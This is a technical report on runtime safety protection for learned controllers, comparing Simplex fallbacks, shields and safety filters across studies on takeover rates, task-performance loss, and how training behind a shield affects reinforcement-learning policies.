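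Over 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 steps on average, at 492.1 volts. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit of 494.4 volts after 130.2 steps, which is 2.8 steps, or 9 milliseconds, later. Even an ideal rule has to act at least one step before a violation, so this one was at most about two steps early. The test covered only one configuration and one way of approaching the limit, so the margin could be larger in other cases.

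For more complicated systems, engineers often cannot prove that the fallback is safe in every state where it is. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof during operation. If a proposed action leads outside the region already proven safe, the system tries to prove that the fallback could keep the next state safe. If the proof succeeds, the system adds the new states to the region and allows the action. If it fails, the system can search for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region and add it to the fallback. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

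The method was tested on a simulated race car. The untrusted controller was a conventional path follower, not a learned one, and the fallback steered the car towards the middle of the track and stopped it. In one set of tests, the system started without any proven region and used only the extended proofs, without repairing the fallback. In 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps, the fallback intervened between 123 and 268 times (0.8% to 1.8% of cycles).

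The difference between 123 and 268 interventions comes from a verification setting, not from the path follower. Before each proof, the system enlarges the set of states to be checked so that one proof covers more of the track. With the smallest enlargement, it completed 2,945 proofs and the fallback intervened 123 times. With an enlargement four times as large, it needed only 803 successful proofs, but more attempts failed because some of the added states were unsafe or hard to verify, so the fallback intervened 268 times.

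Extending the region cannot remove interventions that safety requires. When the path follower drove too close to the edge of the track, the proof failed and the fallback had to steer the car away. A controller whose goal conflicts with the safety rule will keep triggering the fallback, no matter how accurately engineers know the safe region.

### Handing control back

The rover's separate return threshold keeps its two controllers from alternating every few steps. Maderbacher and colleagues observed such alternation in a simulation of two connected water tanks that had no separate return threshold. The untrusted controller always requested a strong inflow. Once the tanks were nearly at their maximum level of 0.8 m, the fallback repeatedly had to close the valve, and control switched rapidly between the two.

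The width of the gap determines how much it helps. If the return threshold lies a distance D further inside the safe region than the takeover threshold, and the system moves at most s per step, the learned controller keeps control for at least about D/s steps after each return. For the rover, this is five steps. A gap would also slow the switching in the water tanks but not stop it, because the untrusted controller would fill them again each time.

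Nesti and colleagues used a large gap between switching thresholds on a real pendulum mounted on a motor-driven arm. Their monitor computes an instability index from the angles and speeds. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region that the fallback can certainly handle. The fallback takes over at 1 and hands back control at 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, the pendulum has to return to within about a third of the distance to the edge. In one demonstration, a strong push made the neural network drive the pendulum towards instability. The fallback took over and brought it back towards balance, and then the network resumed.

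A wider gap reduces the number of takeovers but makes each one longer. The microgrid results show the second effect. Damare and colleagues' system returns control to the neural network when h is large enough to stay positive for another m steps at its current rate of change and the measured quantities are far enough from their limits. With m = 2, the fallback stayed in charge for 7 or 8 steps on average, depending on the configuration. With m = 4, it stayed for 16 to 19 steps, or up to 61 milliseconds. Longer takeovers reduce performance somewhat, because the fallback took 102 to 116 milliseconds on average to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 to 81 for the neural network.

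The longer takeovers helped when Damare and colleagues retrained the network during them. With m = 2, the retrained networks still failed in some of the states that the attack had found. With m = 3 or 4, they failed in none of them, probably because the longer takeovers had provided more training data. In the first configuration, for example, retraining ran for 56 steps with m = 2 and 128 steps with m = 4. Spending more time under the fallback can therefore reduce the number of later takeovers.

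A fixed gap does not account for what the learned controller would do after regaining control. For the pendulum and the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues first simulate the learned controller for 10 steps and return control only if it would not trigger another takeover in that time. The learned controller can therefore regain control near the boundary if it would move the system away from it. In their experiments, the exact simulation length and gap width made little difference. Neither affects safety, because the decision module still checks every action after the return.

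Luo and colleagues' planner looks further ahead, simulating 500 possible futures over the next three stretches of road with varying weather, traffic and sensor faults. It returns control to the neural network if doing so gives the best expected balance of speed and safety after subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of earlier switches. The penalty does not apply to switches to the autopilot. The car also does not return control to the network at intersections, in roundabouts or during lane changes.

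Luo and colleagues compared the planner with a greedy rule that considers only the immediate reward in both directions. The table shows the average number of returns per run.

| Track | Greedy rule, cameras working | Planner, cameras working | Greedy rule, camera blocked | Planner, camera blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
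| 4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

With working cameras, the planner switched back 36% to 53% less often than the greedy rule. With a blocked camera, it switched back more often on two tracks, but the car failed to finish in only 6 of 120 runs, compared with 33 of 120 with the greedy rule. The number of switches alone is therefore not a good measure of a switching rule.

On the three tracks that the autopilot could usually finish, median travel times with working cameras were 251, 565 and 146 seconds under one-way switching, where the fallback never returns control. With the planner, they were 152, 362 and 106 seconds.

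Some systems are sensitive even to a single switch. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, where small changes in the control signal can matter. The paper proposes blending the two controllers' commands, with weights that change during operation. The number of takeovers then means little, and the weight given to the fallback would be a more useful measure.

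### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table lists the main results with the unit in which the researchers counted.

| System and study | Unit | Rate | Difficulty of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, Phan and colleagues, 2019 | Runs with a takeover | 456 of 10,000 (4.6%) | Same obstacles as in training; network retrained during the test |
| Artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues, 2019 | Runs with a takeover | 250 of the first 400 (62.5%), then 0 of 9,600 | Deliberately under-trained network, retrained during the test |
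| Pendulum, Phan and colleagues, 2019 | Runs with a takeover | 28 of 2,000 (1.4%) | Deliberately under-trained network, retrained during the test |
| Microgrid, Damare and colleagues, 2022 | 10-second runs with a takeover | 0 of 300 | Well-trained networks, random starting states |
| Microgrid under attack, Damare and colleagues, 2022 | Starting states from which the attack succeeded | 5 to 8 per 100,000 | Deliberate search for inputs that mislead the network |
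| Simulated car, Luo and colleagues, 2023 | Returns to the network per run, with the planner | 0.7 to 3.0 | Random weather, working cameras, unverified fallback |
| Simulated car with a blocked camera, Luo and colleagues, 2023 | Returns to the network per run, with the planner | 2.2 to 4.2 | Permanent fault starting at a random time |
| Race car, Maderbacher and colleagues, 2025 | Control cycles under the fallback | 123 to 268 of 15,000 (0.8% to 1.8%) | Conventional controller; no proven region at the start |

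Converting everything to one unit would not make the rates comparable, because the choice of unit changes the ratio between the microgrid and the rover by a factor of about 30. The 300 microgrid runs total 50 minutes of operation with no takeovers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6 per hour. The rover had about 12 affected runs per hour of driving, so the microgrid's upper limit per hour is about a third of the rover's rate. But the microgrid controller makes a decision every 3.2 milliseconds and the rover's every 100 milliseconds, so the microgrid's upper limit per decision is about a hundredth of the rover's rate.

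An average would also depend on which experiments it included. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained two of their controllers so that retraining would have something to correct, while Damare and colleagues wanted their networks to work well from the start. None of these tests used situations recorded in real operation, so even a single system's takeover rate predicts takeovers in service only if the controller stays the same and meets conditions similar to those in the test.

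## How much task performance is lost?

A takeover doesn't reduce performance if the fallback does the task as well as the learned controller, but no work gets done during the takeover if the fallback only stops the machine. The loss therefore depends on how good the fallback is and how often it acts. A shield or fallback can also raise the average score by preventing crashes that would have ended the task early. Published comparisons include losses, gains and cases with hardly any difference.

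### A simple estimate

Let f be the fallback share, and let r be the fallback's performance per unit of time relative to the learned controller's. A fallback with r = 1 works just as well, one with r = 0 makes no progress, and one that moves the machine away from its target has a negative r. If the learned controller alone scores 1, the protected system scores

(1 − f) + f·r

and the loss is f(1 − r). With a fallback share of 5%, a fallback that makes no progress leaves 95% of the performance, and one that works half as well leaves 97.5%. For a task of fixed size, such as a delivery, this means that the job takes 5.3% or 2.6% longer.

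The average loss can be spread very unevenly across runs. On Phan and colleagues' rover, the fallback drove about 5% of the time, all of it in 4.6% of the runs. In those runs, it drove for about as long as a normal run lasts. If it made no progress on average, those runs took about twice as long as normal and the others lost nothing. Under a tight deadline, the affected runs would fail.

The formula weights every moment equally, although takeovers may cluster where most of the reward is at stake. It also assumes that the learned controller works as well after a takeover as before. For example, a car that the fallback has stopped needs time to get back up to speed, but the formula counts this time as normal driving. The fallback share can also depend on the fallback, because a poor one may leave the machine in a state where the learned controller proposes the same unsafe action again. Finally,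 the formula leaves out the crashes that the protection prevents and any effect of the protection on training.

### Five systems with and without a shield

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared shielded and unshielded controllers in five simulations. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as the bounce of a ball.

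| System | Safety rule | What counts as cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Cross the finishing line before time runs out | Price of the steps, with fast steps dearer than slow ones |
| Bouncing ball | Keep the ball bouncing for 120 seconds | Number of hits |
| Cruise control | Do not hit the car in front | Following at a greater distance |
| Voltage converter | Keep the output within 0.5 V of 15 V | Voltage error plus number of switching operations |
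| Oil pump | Keep the stored volume between two limits | Stored volume over time |

They trained unshielded controllers with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for a safety violation, and tested them alone and with a shield added after training. They also trained controllers that had the shield from the start. They repeated each training ten times, with 1,000 test runs per repetition.

The results were similar across the five systems. Unshielded controllers trained with a low penalty had the lowest cost but broke the safety rule. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them. Among the shielded controllers, those trained with the shield from the start did better than those given it after training.

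The tests favour the unshielded controllers because the reported cost leaves out the penalty for violations. In the bouncing-ball task, for example, a controller trained with no penalty can achieve zero cost by never hitting the ball, which soon stops bouncing. With a penalty of 1,000, a near-optimal unshielded strategy hit the ball about 48 times in 120 seconds and was still not safe.

Some performance loss is unavoidable, because in most of these systems the best-performing behaviour lies close to the safety limit. The cruise controller performs best when it follows closely, the pump when it stores little oil, and the walker when it takes slow steps for as long as it can still finish in time. A shield that keeps the system some distance from the limit therefore removes some of the best options.

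For cruise control, Brorholt and colleagues also tested different ways of choosing among the safe actions when the shield intervenes. The controller trained without a shield had completed 12,000 runs with a penalty of 10.

| Use of the shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added afterwards, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added afterwards, chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
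| Added afterwards, chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Added afterwards, controller's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| In place from the start of training | 6,912 | Not applicable |

Adding the shield after training led to a 65% higher cost than training with it from the start, and the best choice of replacement actions only reduced this difference to 56%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a controller trained without the shield may have learned a strategy that conflicts with it. The shield can correct each unsafe action, but the controller keeps following a strategy that relied on those actions.

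The number of interventions was a poor guide to task performance. Among the shields added afterwards, the one that intervened most performed best, and the one that intervened least performed worst. A car that follows the one in front closely probably needs more corrections but also does its job better. Tuning a shield to intervene as rarely as possible may therefore make the system slightly worse at its task.

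Brorholt and colleagues built these shields by simulating sample points in each small region of the state space. This is faster than a rigorous calculation but can miss a dangerous transition, so the shields do not come with a formal proof. They found no violations when they tested the shields used in these comparisons.

### Refuel and the value of a gamble

Protection can also reduce performance when there is too little time for the safe route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) includes a task called Refuel, in which a rover has to cross a six-by-six grid to the opposite corner. An obstacle lies on the diagonal, every move uses energy, and the rover can recharge only at certain stations. Its movements are partly random, and it gets only noisy readings of its position and battery.

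The shield makes the rover turn back to recharge just before it could get too far from a station, so the rover may need several attempts before its random movements carry it far enough. The unshielded rover can risk continuing. It reaches the target in under 13 steps in many runs, but runs out of energy in others. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover did better because the shielded one never arrived in time. The difference faded as Carr and colleagues allowed longer episodes.

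Suppose, for example, that a rover's unshielded dash has a 60% chance of reaching the target and otherwise drains the battery. A shielded attempt has only a 30% chance, but after a failure the rover can recharge and try again. Each shielded attempt takes 20 steps, and the rover's chance of having arrived after n attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Time allowed | Unshielded dash arrives | Shielded rover arrives |
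|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 60% | 30% |
| 60 steps | 60% | 66% |
| 100 steps | 60% | 83% |

The scoring also favours taking the risk. The rover earns 10 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, so running out of energy scores the same as arriving too late. If stranding the rover were very expensive, the unshielded strategy could be worse even in a short episode.

Other tasks in the same study gave different results. In Obstacle, a robot moving through a maze loses 1 point per step, loses 1,000 points for hitting a trap and gains 1,000 points for reaching the exit. Without a shield, a robot that chose its actions at random almost always crashed, after about 12 steps on average. The shield added no skill at the task, but it made crashing impossible, and the robot reached the exit after about 47 steps with a nearly perfect score of roughly 950 points.

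In Evade, where a robot has to reach a door while avoiding a faster one, the shield made little difference to the trained controller. It often blocked nothing, and when it did block an action, the robot usually had an equally good alternative. The blocked actions would also rarely have led to a collision. The task was hard mainly because the door was difficult to find by trial and error, and a shield removes dangerous actions without directing the controller towards the target. A robot acting at random reached the door in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it.

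### Snake, where protection raises the score

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) tests a shield in a two-player version of Snake, where each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first and loses if it crashes. While the snake is on its way to a crossing, the shield calculates the risk of collision in each corridor, looking 15 steps ahead, and blocks the corridors where the risk is too high. The controller won about 96% of its games with the shield and about 54% without it.

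The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 100 games per controller. But the unshielded controller was a weak baseline. It observed only the distance to the next apple, so it could not see the other snake or learn to avoid it. The shield used a model of both snakes, so much of the gain came from information that the learned controller lacked.

The extended study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), includes a better test, in which a neural network received the map and the positions of both snakes and all apples. The test used a different map, and the rewards encouraged the snake to take risks by cutting off its opponent. The network, trained without a shield, won 870 of 1,000 games without one and 913 with one. The shield added about 4 wins per 100 games, compared with 42 for the simpler controller.

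The average reward rose 23%, from 78.13 to 95.97, but the number of wins rose only 5%. The reward also counts apples and subtracts 100 points for a loss, so the same protection looks more valuable when measured by reward than by wins.

The shield blocked any option with a collision risk above 1%, unless every option was that risky. The shielded snake never lost through a collision. It failed to win 87 games, all because the opponent finished its apples first. The shield may have caused some of these defeats. In another experiment with a more cautious snake, Könighofer and colleagues found that a 1% limit gave slightly lower rewards during training than a much looser one. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to win.

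### What replaces a blocked action

The loss from an intervention also depends on what the machine does instead. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the methods into three groups. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for another, such as the fallback's action or a random safe one. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as a safety filter does. Masking lets the controller choose only among safe actions, as a preemptive shield does.

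When a controller chooses among a small number of separate actions, masking the unsafe ones preserves its relative preferences among the safe ones. Suppose a controller chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and A is unsafe. Masking removes A and scales up the others in proportion, so B rises to 75% and C to 25%. If the system instead replaces A with a random safe action, B rises to 60% and C to 40%, so the system takes C, the less favoured action, more often than it would with masking. If C is the fallback's action and always replaces A, its probability rises to 70%.

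For continuous commands, the survey proposes a simple form of masking that compresses the full range of commands into a smaller safe range with the same centre. If a car's commands run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration) and every command up to 0.2 is safe, the largest safe range centred on zero is −0.2 to 0.2, which covers only a third of the safe commands.

| Method | Unsafe command of 0.8 becomes | Safe command of −0.5 becomes |
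|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −1 | −0.5 |
| Random replacement | Between −1 and 0.2, on average −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Projection | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Masking with a centred range | 0.16 | −0.1 |

In this example, projection changes the proposed command least. Masking gives a similar result for the unsafe command, but it also weakens a braking command that needed no correction. A controller trained with the mask can adapt to the new scale, but it still cannot brake harder than −0.2 in this state. The survey suggests using more flexible shapes for the safe range to reduce this loss.

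The smallest change to a command does not always lose the least task performance. A car that has to get round an obstacle may lose less time by steering firmly to one side than by making a series of minimal corrections that leave it moving slowly along the edge of the safe region.

### Fallbacks that leave the machine stuck

A fallback that stops safely can prevent the learned controller from ever finishing its task. Suppose a delivery robot meets a parked cart and its learned controller proposes to squeeze past. The decision module rejects this and the fallback stops the robot. The sensor readings barely change, so the controller proposes the same manoeuvre and the module rejects it again. If this happens a fifth of the way through a run and nobody moves the cart, the fallback share is 80% and r is 0, so a single takeover reduces the robot's performance over the whole run to 20% of normal.

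This can happen in model predictive shielding, a form of Simplex that Bastani (2019) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The decision module checks each action by simulating the fallback, here called the backup policy. Bastani notes that the backup can itself be trained with reinforcement learning, because the system verifies safety during operation. Engineers could therefore use a backup trained to recover with less delay instead of a simple braking rule.

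Even a skilled backup may act without regard to the task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) identify this as a common reason the original method hinders progress. Their version adds a local planner that searches for a safe recovery with good short-term progress and a high expected long-term reward. In the example, the planner might move the robot back a little and then around the other side of the cart. They also train the learned policy on these recovery plans so that it can propose better actions.

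A good planner raises r in the simple formula and can also lower f, because it takes the robot to a place from which the learned controller can continue. The fallback on Phan and colleagues' rover chooses a random safe heading, which is a cruder way to leave the spot but also puts the learned controller in a new situation.

### Protection against poor performance

In some systems, the main danger is that the learned controller performs badly under unusual conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) studies three such controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage decides how fast to send data over a network, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

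Their system, ReGuard, searches for conditions in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference under the same conditions. The reference is the best of several conventional methods for Sage and Park, and an idealised planner for Pensieve. This comparison separates conditions in which the controller makes avoidable mistakes from those in which every controller would struggle. In one scenario with occasional data loss, for example, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a conventional method.

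ReGuard then compares the two controllers' decisions and derives simple rules from them. For example, a rule might make the system send a little faster when the delay is high and the sending rate is low. If no rule applies, the learned controller's action is unchanged. Hè and colleagues repeated the search against the protected controller and learned a new set of rules in each round.

| Controller | Gap under normal conditions | Worst gap found | Share of gap removed in first round | Gap found after three rounds |
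|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (video quality, logarithmic scale) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% | 1.24 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% | 2.4% |

The paper gives Park's original gap as 43.5% in one experiment and 33.5% in another, so the exact improvement over three rounds is uncertain, but the remaining gap is small in either case.

Here the alternative can outperform the learned controller, so r is greater than 1. With a gap of 63.8%, Sage achieves 36.2% of the best conventional method's performance, which makes r about 2.8. A real fallback would gain less, because engineers would have to choose one method in advance, while this comparison uses whichever method did best in each scenario.

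A narrow correction can help with mistakes like Park's. In one scenario, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. A conventional rule that estimates completion times sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast servers. ReGuard's rules detect this situation and direct Park towards the idle servers, but otherwise leave its ranking of the servers unchanged.

The rules did not reduce performance under normal conditions. They narrowed the small gaps under those conditions by 18.7% to 36.1%, which for Sage is at most about 0.6 percentage points. The large gains therefore apply to rare conditions found by a search, and the average benefit in operation depends on how often such conditions occur. The result also provides little evidence about how much performance a verified fallback loses, because ReGuard learns its rules from examples and they do not guarantee any minimum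 performance.

### When protection pays

The simple formula can be combined with the crash calculation from the beginning of the report. There, G is the return of a run without a crash, p is the unprotected controller's crash probability, and a crashed run scores −C. If the fallback takes f(1 − r)G from each run and prevents every crash, protection raises the average return when

p(G + C) > f(1 − r)G

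With a fallback share of 5% and a fallback that performs half as well as the learned controller, the right-hand side is 2.5% of G. If a crash scores zero, protection raises the average score when the unprotected controller crashes in more than 2.5% of runs. The threshold falls to 1.25% if a crash scores −G, and to 0.25% if it scores −9G.

In the short Refuel episodes, the shielded rover never arrives, so it earns no return. Running out of battery also scores zero, so the unshielded rover has the higher average if it arrives at least occasionally. In Obstacle, crashes are likely and heavily penalized, so the shield raises the return even though it makes the robot take a longer route. In Evade, the shield neither prevents nor causes much loss of return. The better Snake controller gains less from its shield than the simple one, probably because it crashes less often.

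Better training lowers the crash probability, and usually the fallback share too, because the controller proposes fewer unsafe actions, but it does not prevent interventions caused by an overly cautious rule. A skilled controller that works close to the true safety limit may crash very rarely and still lose performance whenever the shield stops it short of that limit. For such a controller, a more accurate safe region or a better fallback recovers more performance than further training.

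## What does training behind a shield do to the policy?

Brorholt and colleagues found that a controller trained with a shield from the start can do its task better than one that gets the shield afterwards. But it may come to depend on the shield and be unsafe or unsuccessful without it. This matters if engineers want to remove the shield after training, or if the shield can fail in service.

### What the learner records

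A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of individual steps, each containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. For example, a car approaching a wall can brake, coast or accelerate, and only braking is safe. The shield replaces the other two actions with braking. If the algorithm records the action the policy proposed, all three actions appear to lead to the same reward and the same next state, so the data don't show that coasting or accelerating would have caused a crash.

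*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing. It also causes trouble when developers build the safety filter into the policy and compute gradients through it. If the filter turns a range of unsafe proposals into the same safe action, a small change within that range doesn't affect the outcome. The gradient is then zero, which gives the algorithm no direction for improvement.

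In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained a policy for simulated teams of robots behind a safety filter, using a common learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). Once they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of runs. The algorithm had overvalued unsafe actions because the filter hid their consequences. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collision states, so training produced hardly any data on the states where mistakes matter most.

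Developers can change what the algorithm records. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, compared five set-ups:

| Training set-up | Protection in training | Action recorded | Reward recorded for an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | Proposed action | Ordinary reward |
| Baseline with penalty | Off | Proposed action | Ordinary reward minus a penalty |
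| Silent replacement | On | Proposed action | Reward of the replacement |
| Penalised replacement | On | Proposed action | Reward of the replacement minus a penalty |
| Corrected action | On | Replacement | Reward of the replacement |

In the car example, a penalty of 5 points would make coasting and accelerating look 5 points worse than braking. If the data recorded the corrected actions instead, it would contain only braking, and the algorithm would have to estimate the value of the other two without data.

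### The ablation study

Hamilton and colleagues ran an ablation study, which changes one part of a system at a time to find out what each part contributes, because they distrusted earlier comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning. When they tried to replicate published results, they found three kinds of unequal treatment. Some studies gave only the safe method easier starting states. Some let the simulation continue after a crash, so the ordinary method also had to learn how to recover from situations that would be final in reality. Others tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary method at its defaults. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when they corrected for these differences. Many studies had also reported only one random seed, although training results vary a lot with the seed.

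They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, protection, set-up and algorithm. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the other two, a spacecraft starting 100 to 150 m away had to dock with another in two or three dimensions. Its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The protection was either a Simplex fallback or a safety filter, and its safe set was either precomputed or simulated. The pendulum task used only a Simplex fallback with a simulated safe set.

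Each agent completed 100 test runs with the shield on and 100 with it off. The agents were trained with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy and learns only from the current policy's behaviour, or soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy and reuses older data.

The next table gives results for PPO agents tested without protection. Those that had protection in training used a precomputed Simplex.

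| Training set-up | 2D: docked | 2D: steps in violation per run | 3D: docked | 3D: steps in violation per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47% | 132 | 23% | 154 |
| Baseline with penalty | 68% | 1.1 | 89% | 0.9 |
| Silent replacement | 83% | 155 | 55% | 134 |
| Penalised replacement | 89% | 1.2 | 93% | 1.0 |
| Corrected action | 0% | 18 | 0% | 15 |

Protection during training made the agents more likely to dock but taught them almost nothing about the speed limit. The penalty cut violations by about 99%, with or without protection. This supports Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that reward design generally matters more than safe exploration. They rated the baseline with penalty the most effective set-up overall, and penalised replacement the best choice when training itself has to be safe.

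The low violation counts for corrected actions are misleading, because these runs lasted only 15 to 18 steps and had a violation at practically every step. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that constant intervention near the limits kept the agents from exploring. Another likely reason is that PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions its own policy chose, and the replacement actions did not come from that policy. On the pendulum, PPO with corrected actions scored 851 of 1,000 points with protection and 307 without, but SAC scored 985 either way.

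### When dependence develops

The following table shows how often the PPO agents docked with the protection on and off.

| Task and protection | Silent replacement, on | Silent replacement, off | Penalised replacement, on | Penalised replacement, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, precomputed Simplex | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| 2D, simulated Simplex | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| 2D, precomputed filter | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
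| 2D, simulated filter | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |
| 3D, precomputed Simplex | 60% | 55% | 94% | 93% |
| 3D, simulated Simplex | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |
| 3D, precomputed filter | 68% | 54% | 89% | 89% |
| 3D, simulated filter | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the shield, partly by chance, and that a penalty makes this less likely. They recommend the precomputed Simplex for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more states by itself. A filter corrects the agent earlier, which produces more repetitive data.

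The comparison between types of protection is less certain than the effect of the penalty. In the 3D task, the simulated filter intervened at almost every step. Agents trained without it docked in 80% of runs on their own, but in only 3% once it was switched on. This result therefore shows that the filter was too restrictive, and gives little evidence about learning.

Chance differences were also large. Protection plays no part in training the baseline with penalty, so its four groups of ten agents in the 2D task should have performed about equally when tested without protection. They docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs. A gap of 20 percentage points between two types of protection could therefore be due to chance.

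Agents can perform worse without protection even if they never trained with it, so a drop in performance when it is removed does not prove that training behind it was the cause. In the 2D task, baseline agents, which had never trained with protection, docked in 73% of runs with the simulated Simplex and 27% without it. Training with silent replacement raised these figures to 92% and 34%, so those agents still needed protection, as the baseline agents did.

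The 2D agents with a simulated Simplex may have stayed dependent on it because the penalty for interventions was so small. They lost 0.001 points per intervention, or about 0.1 points for their average of 108 interventions, while docking earned 1 point. The penalty for exceeding the speed limit was at least 0.1 points per step. With the precomputed Simplex, silently trained agents had returns of about −23 even with the protection on, and under the scoring rules only speeding can explain such a large loss. Agents trained with penalties behind this Simplex therefore probably received the speeding penalty as well, and they needed only about one intervention per run. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the intervention penalty.

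They also conclude that PPO benefits more from protection than SAC, but the evidence is limited because SAC docked in at most about 11% of runs in any set-up and the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. On the pendulum, where SAC did learn the task, silent replacement caused hardly any dependence on protection, as the average run length without it implies one fall in 1,000 runs.

### Training only on replaced actions

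Phan and colleagues found much stronger dependence in policies trained to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. They used two methods to handle unrecoverable actions during training. In the first, the fallback's action replaced every unrecoverable action, and the algorithm learned from the replacement, as in the corrected-action set-up. In the second, the algorithm learned from the unrecoverable action itself, with a penalty, and the fallback then ended the run safely. They trained policies for one million steps with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, on-policy) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG, off-policy), and tested each policy from the same 1,000 starting states.

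| Algorithm and training method | Test runs with an unrecoverable action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, replaced actions | 1,000 of 1,000 | 112.53 |
| TRPO, penalised actions | 0 of 1,000 | 4,603.97 |
| DDPG, replaced actions | 1,000 of 1,000 | 61.52 |
| DDPG, penalised actions | 0 of 1,000 | 4,596.04 |

The penalty for an unrecoverable action in this experiment was mainly the loss of future reward. The action earned nothing and ended a run that could have lasted 500 steps, whereas an ordinary step earned up to 10 points. The two methods differed both in the recorded action and in whether the run continued, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

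Replacing unrecoverable actions with random recoverable ones did not help. Both algorithms again produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, with average returns of 183.36 for TRPO and 5.93 for DDPG. TRPO's reported return and its reported average run length of 1.93 steps cannot both be right, because a step earns at most 10 points.

Each test run ended at the first unrecoverable action, so the returns do not measure how well the policies would have worked behind the shield. A policy that needed one correction after 15 steps and then balanced the pendulum perfectly would have scored as badly as one that needed a correction at every step. The experiment is strong evidence that the policies depended on the shield, but the differences in return do not estimate lost performance.

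### When protection improves training

In a more recent experiment, policies trained and run with protection did better than policies that never had it. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer intervals save computing and communication but leave the system uncorrected for longer. If the protection predicted too large a tilt, it substituted a fallback command and the shortest interval, and the policy lost 100 points.

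They then trained other policies without either the override or its penalty. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| System | Interval with protection | Interval without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Without protection, the policies had to send commands 1.27 to 1.84 times as often as with it. Horizontal deviation from the target position roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the quadrotor.

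This does not contradict the pendulum result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Phan and colleagues tested what a policy does after losing its protection. Haroon and colleagues compared policies that always had protection with policies that never had it, and did not report what happens when a protected policy loses its shield. The protected policies in the table triggered an override in only 0.04% to 1.96% of decisions, but those overrides could still have been necessary.

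Haroon and colleagues also trained policies with an adjustable penalty for predicted violations but no override, which helps separate the effects of the two. The intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than with protection, and the policies exceeded the tilt threshold in 8% of steps for the pendulum, none for the cart and 35% for the quadrotor. In these tasks, unlike in spacecraft docking, a penalty alone was not a good substitute for protection during training.

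The benefit extended only partly to a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which Haroon and colleagues trained with SAC. Without the protection, the interval stayed at about 0.31 s, but the tilt roughly doubled. A penalty without an override worked about as well as the protection and caused no violations. On their pendulum, PPO's best interval was only about 0.09 s, compared with 0.397 s for an off-policy method. Hamilton and colleagues had found PPO better suited to protection, so neither type of algorithm is a reliable choice in general.

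### Training a policy to work without its shield

If developers have a realistic simulator in which crashes do no harm, they can train the policy without a shield and penalise violations. If training has to be safe, they can block unsafe actions but still penalise the policy for proposing them. Phan and colleagues retrain the rover online this way. The penalty must be large compared with what the policy gains by relying on the shield.

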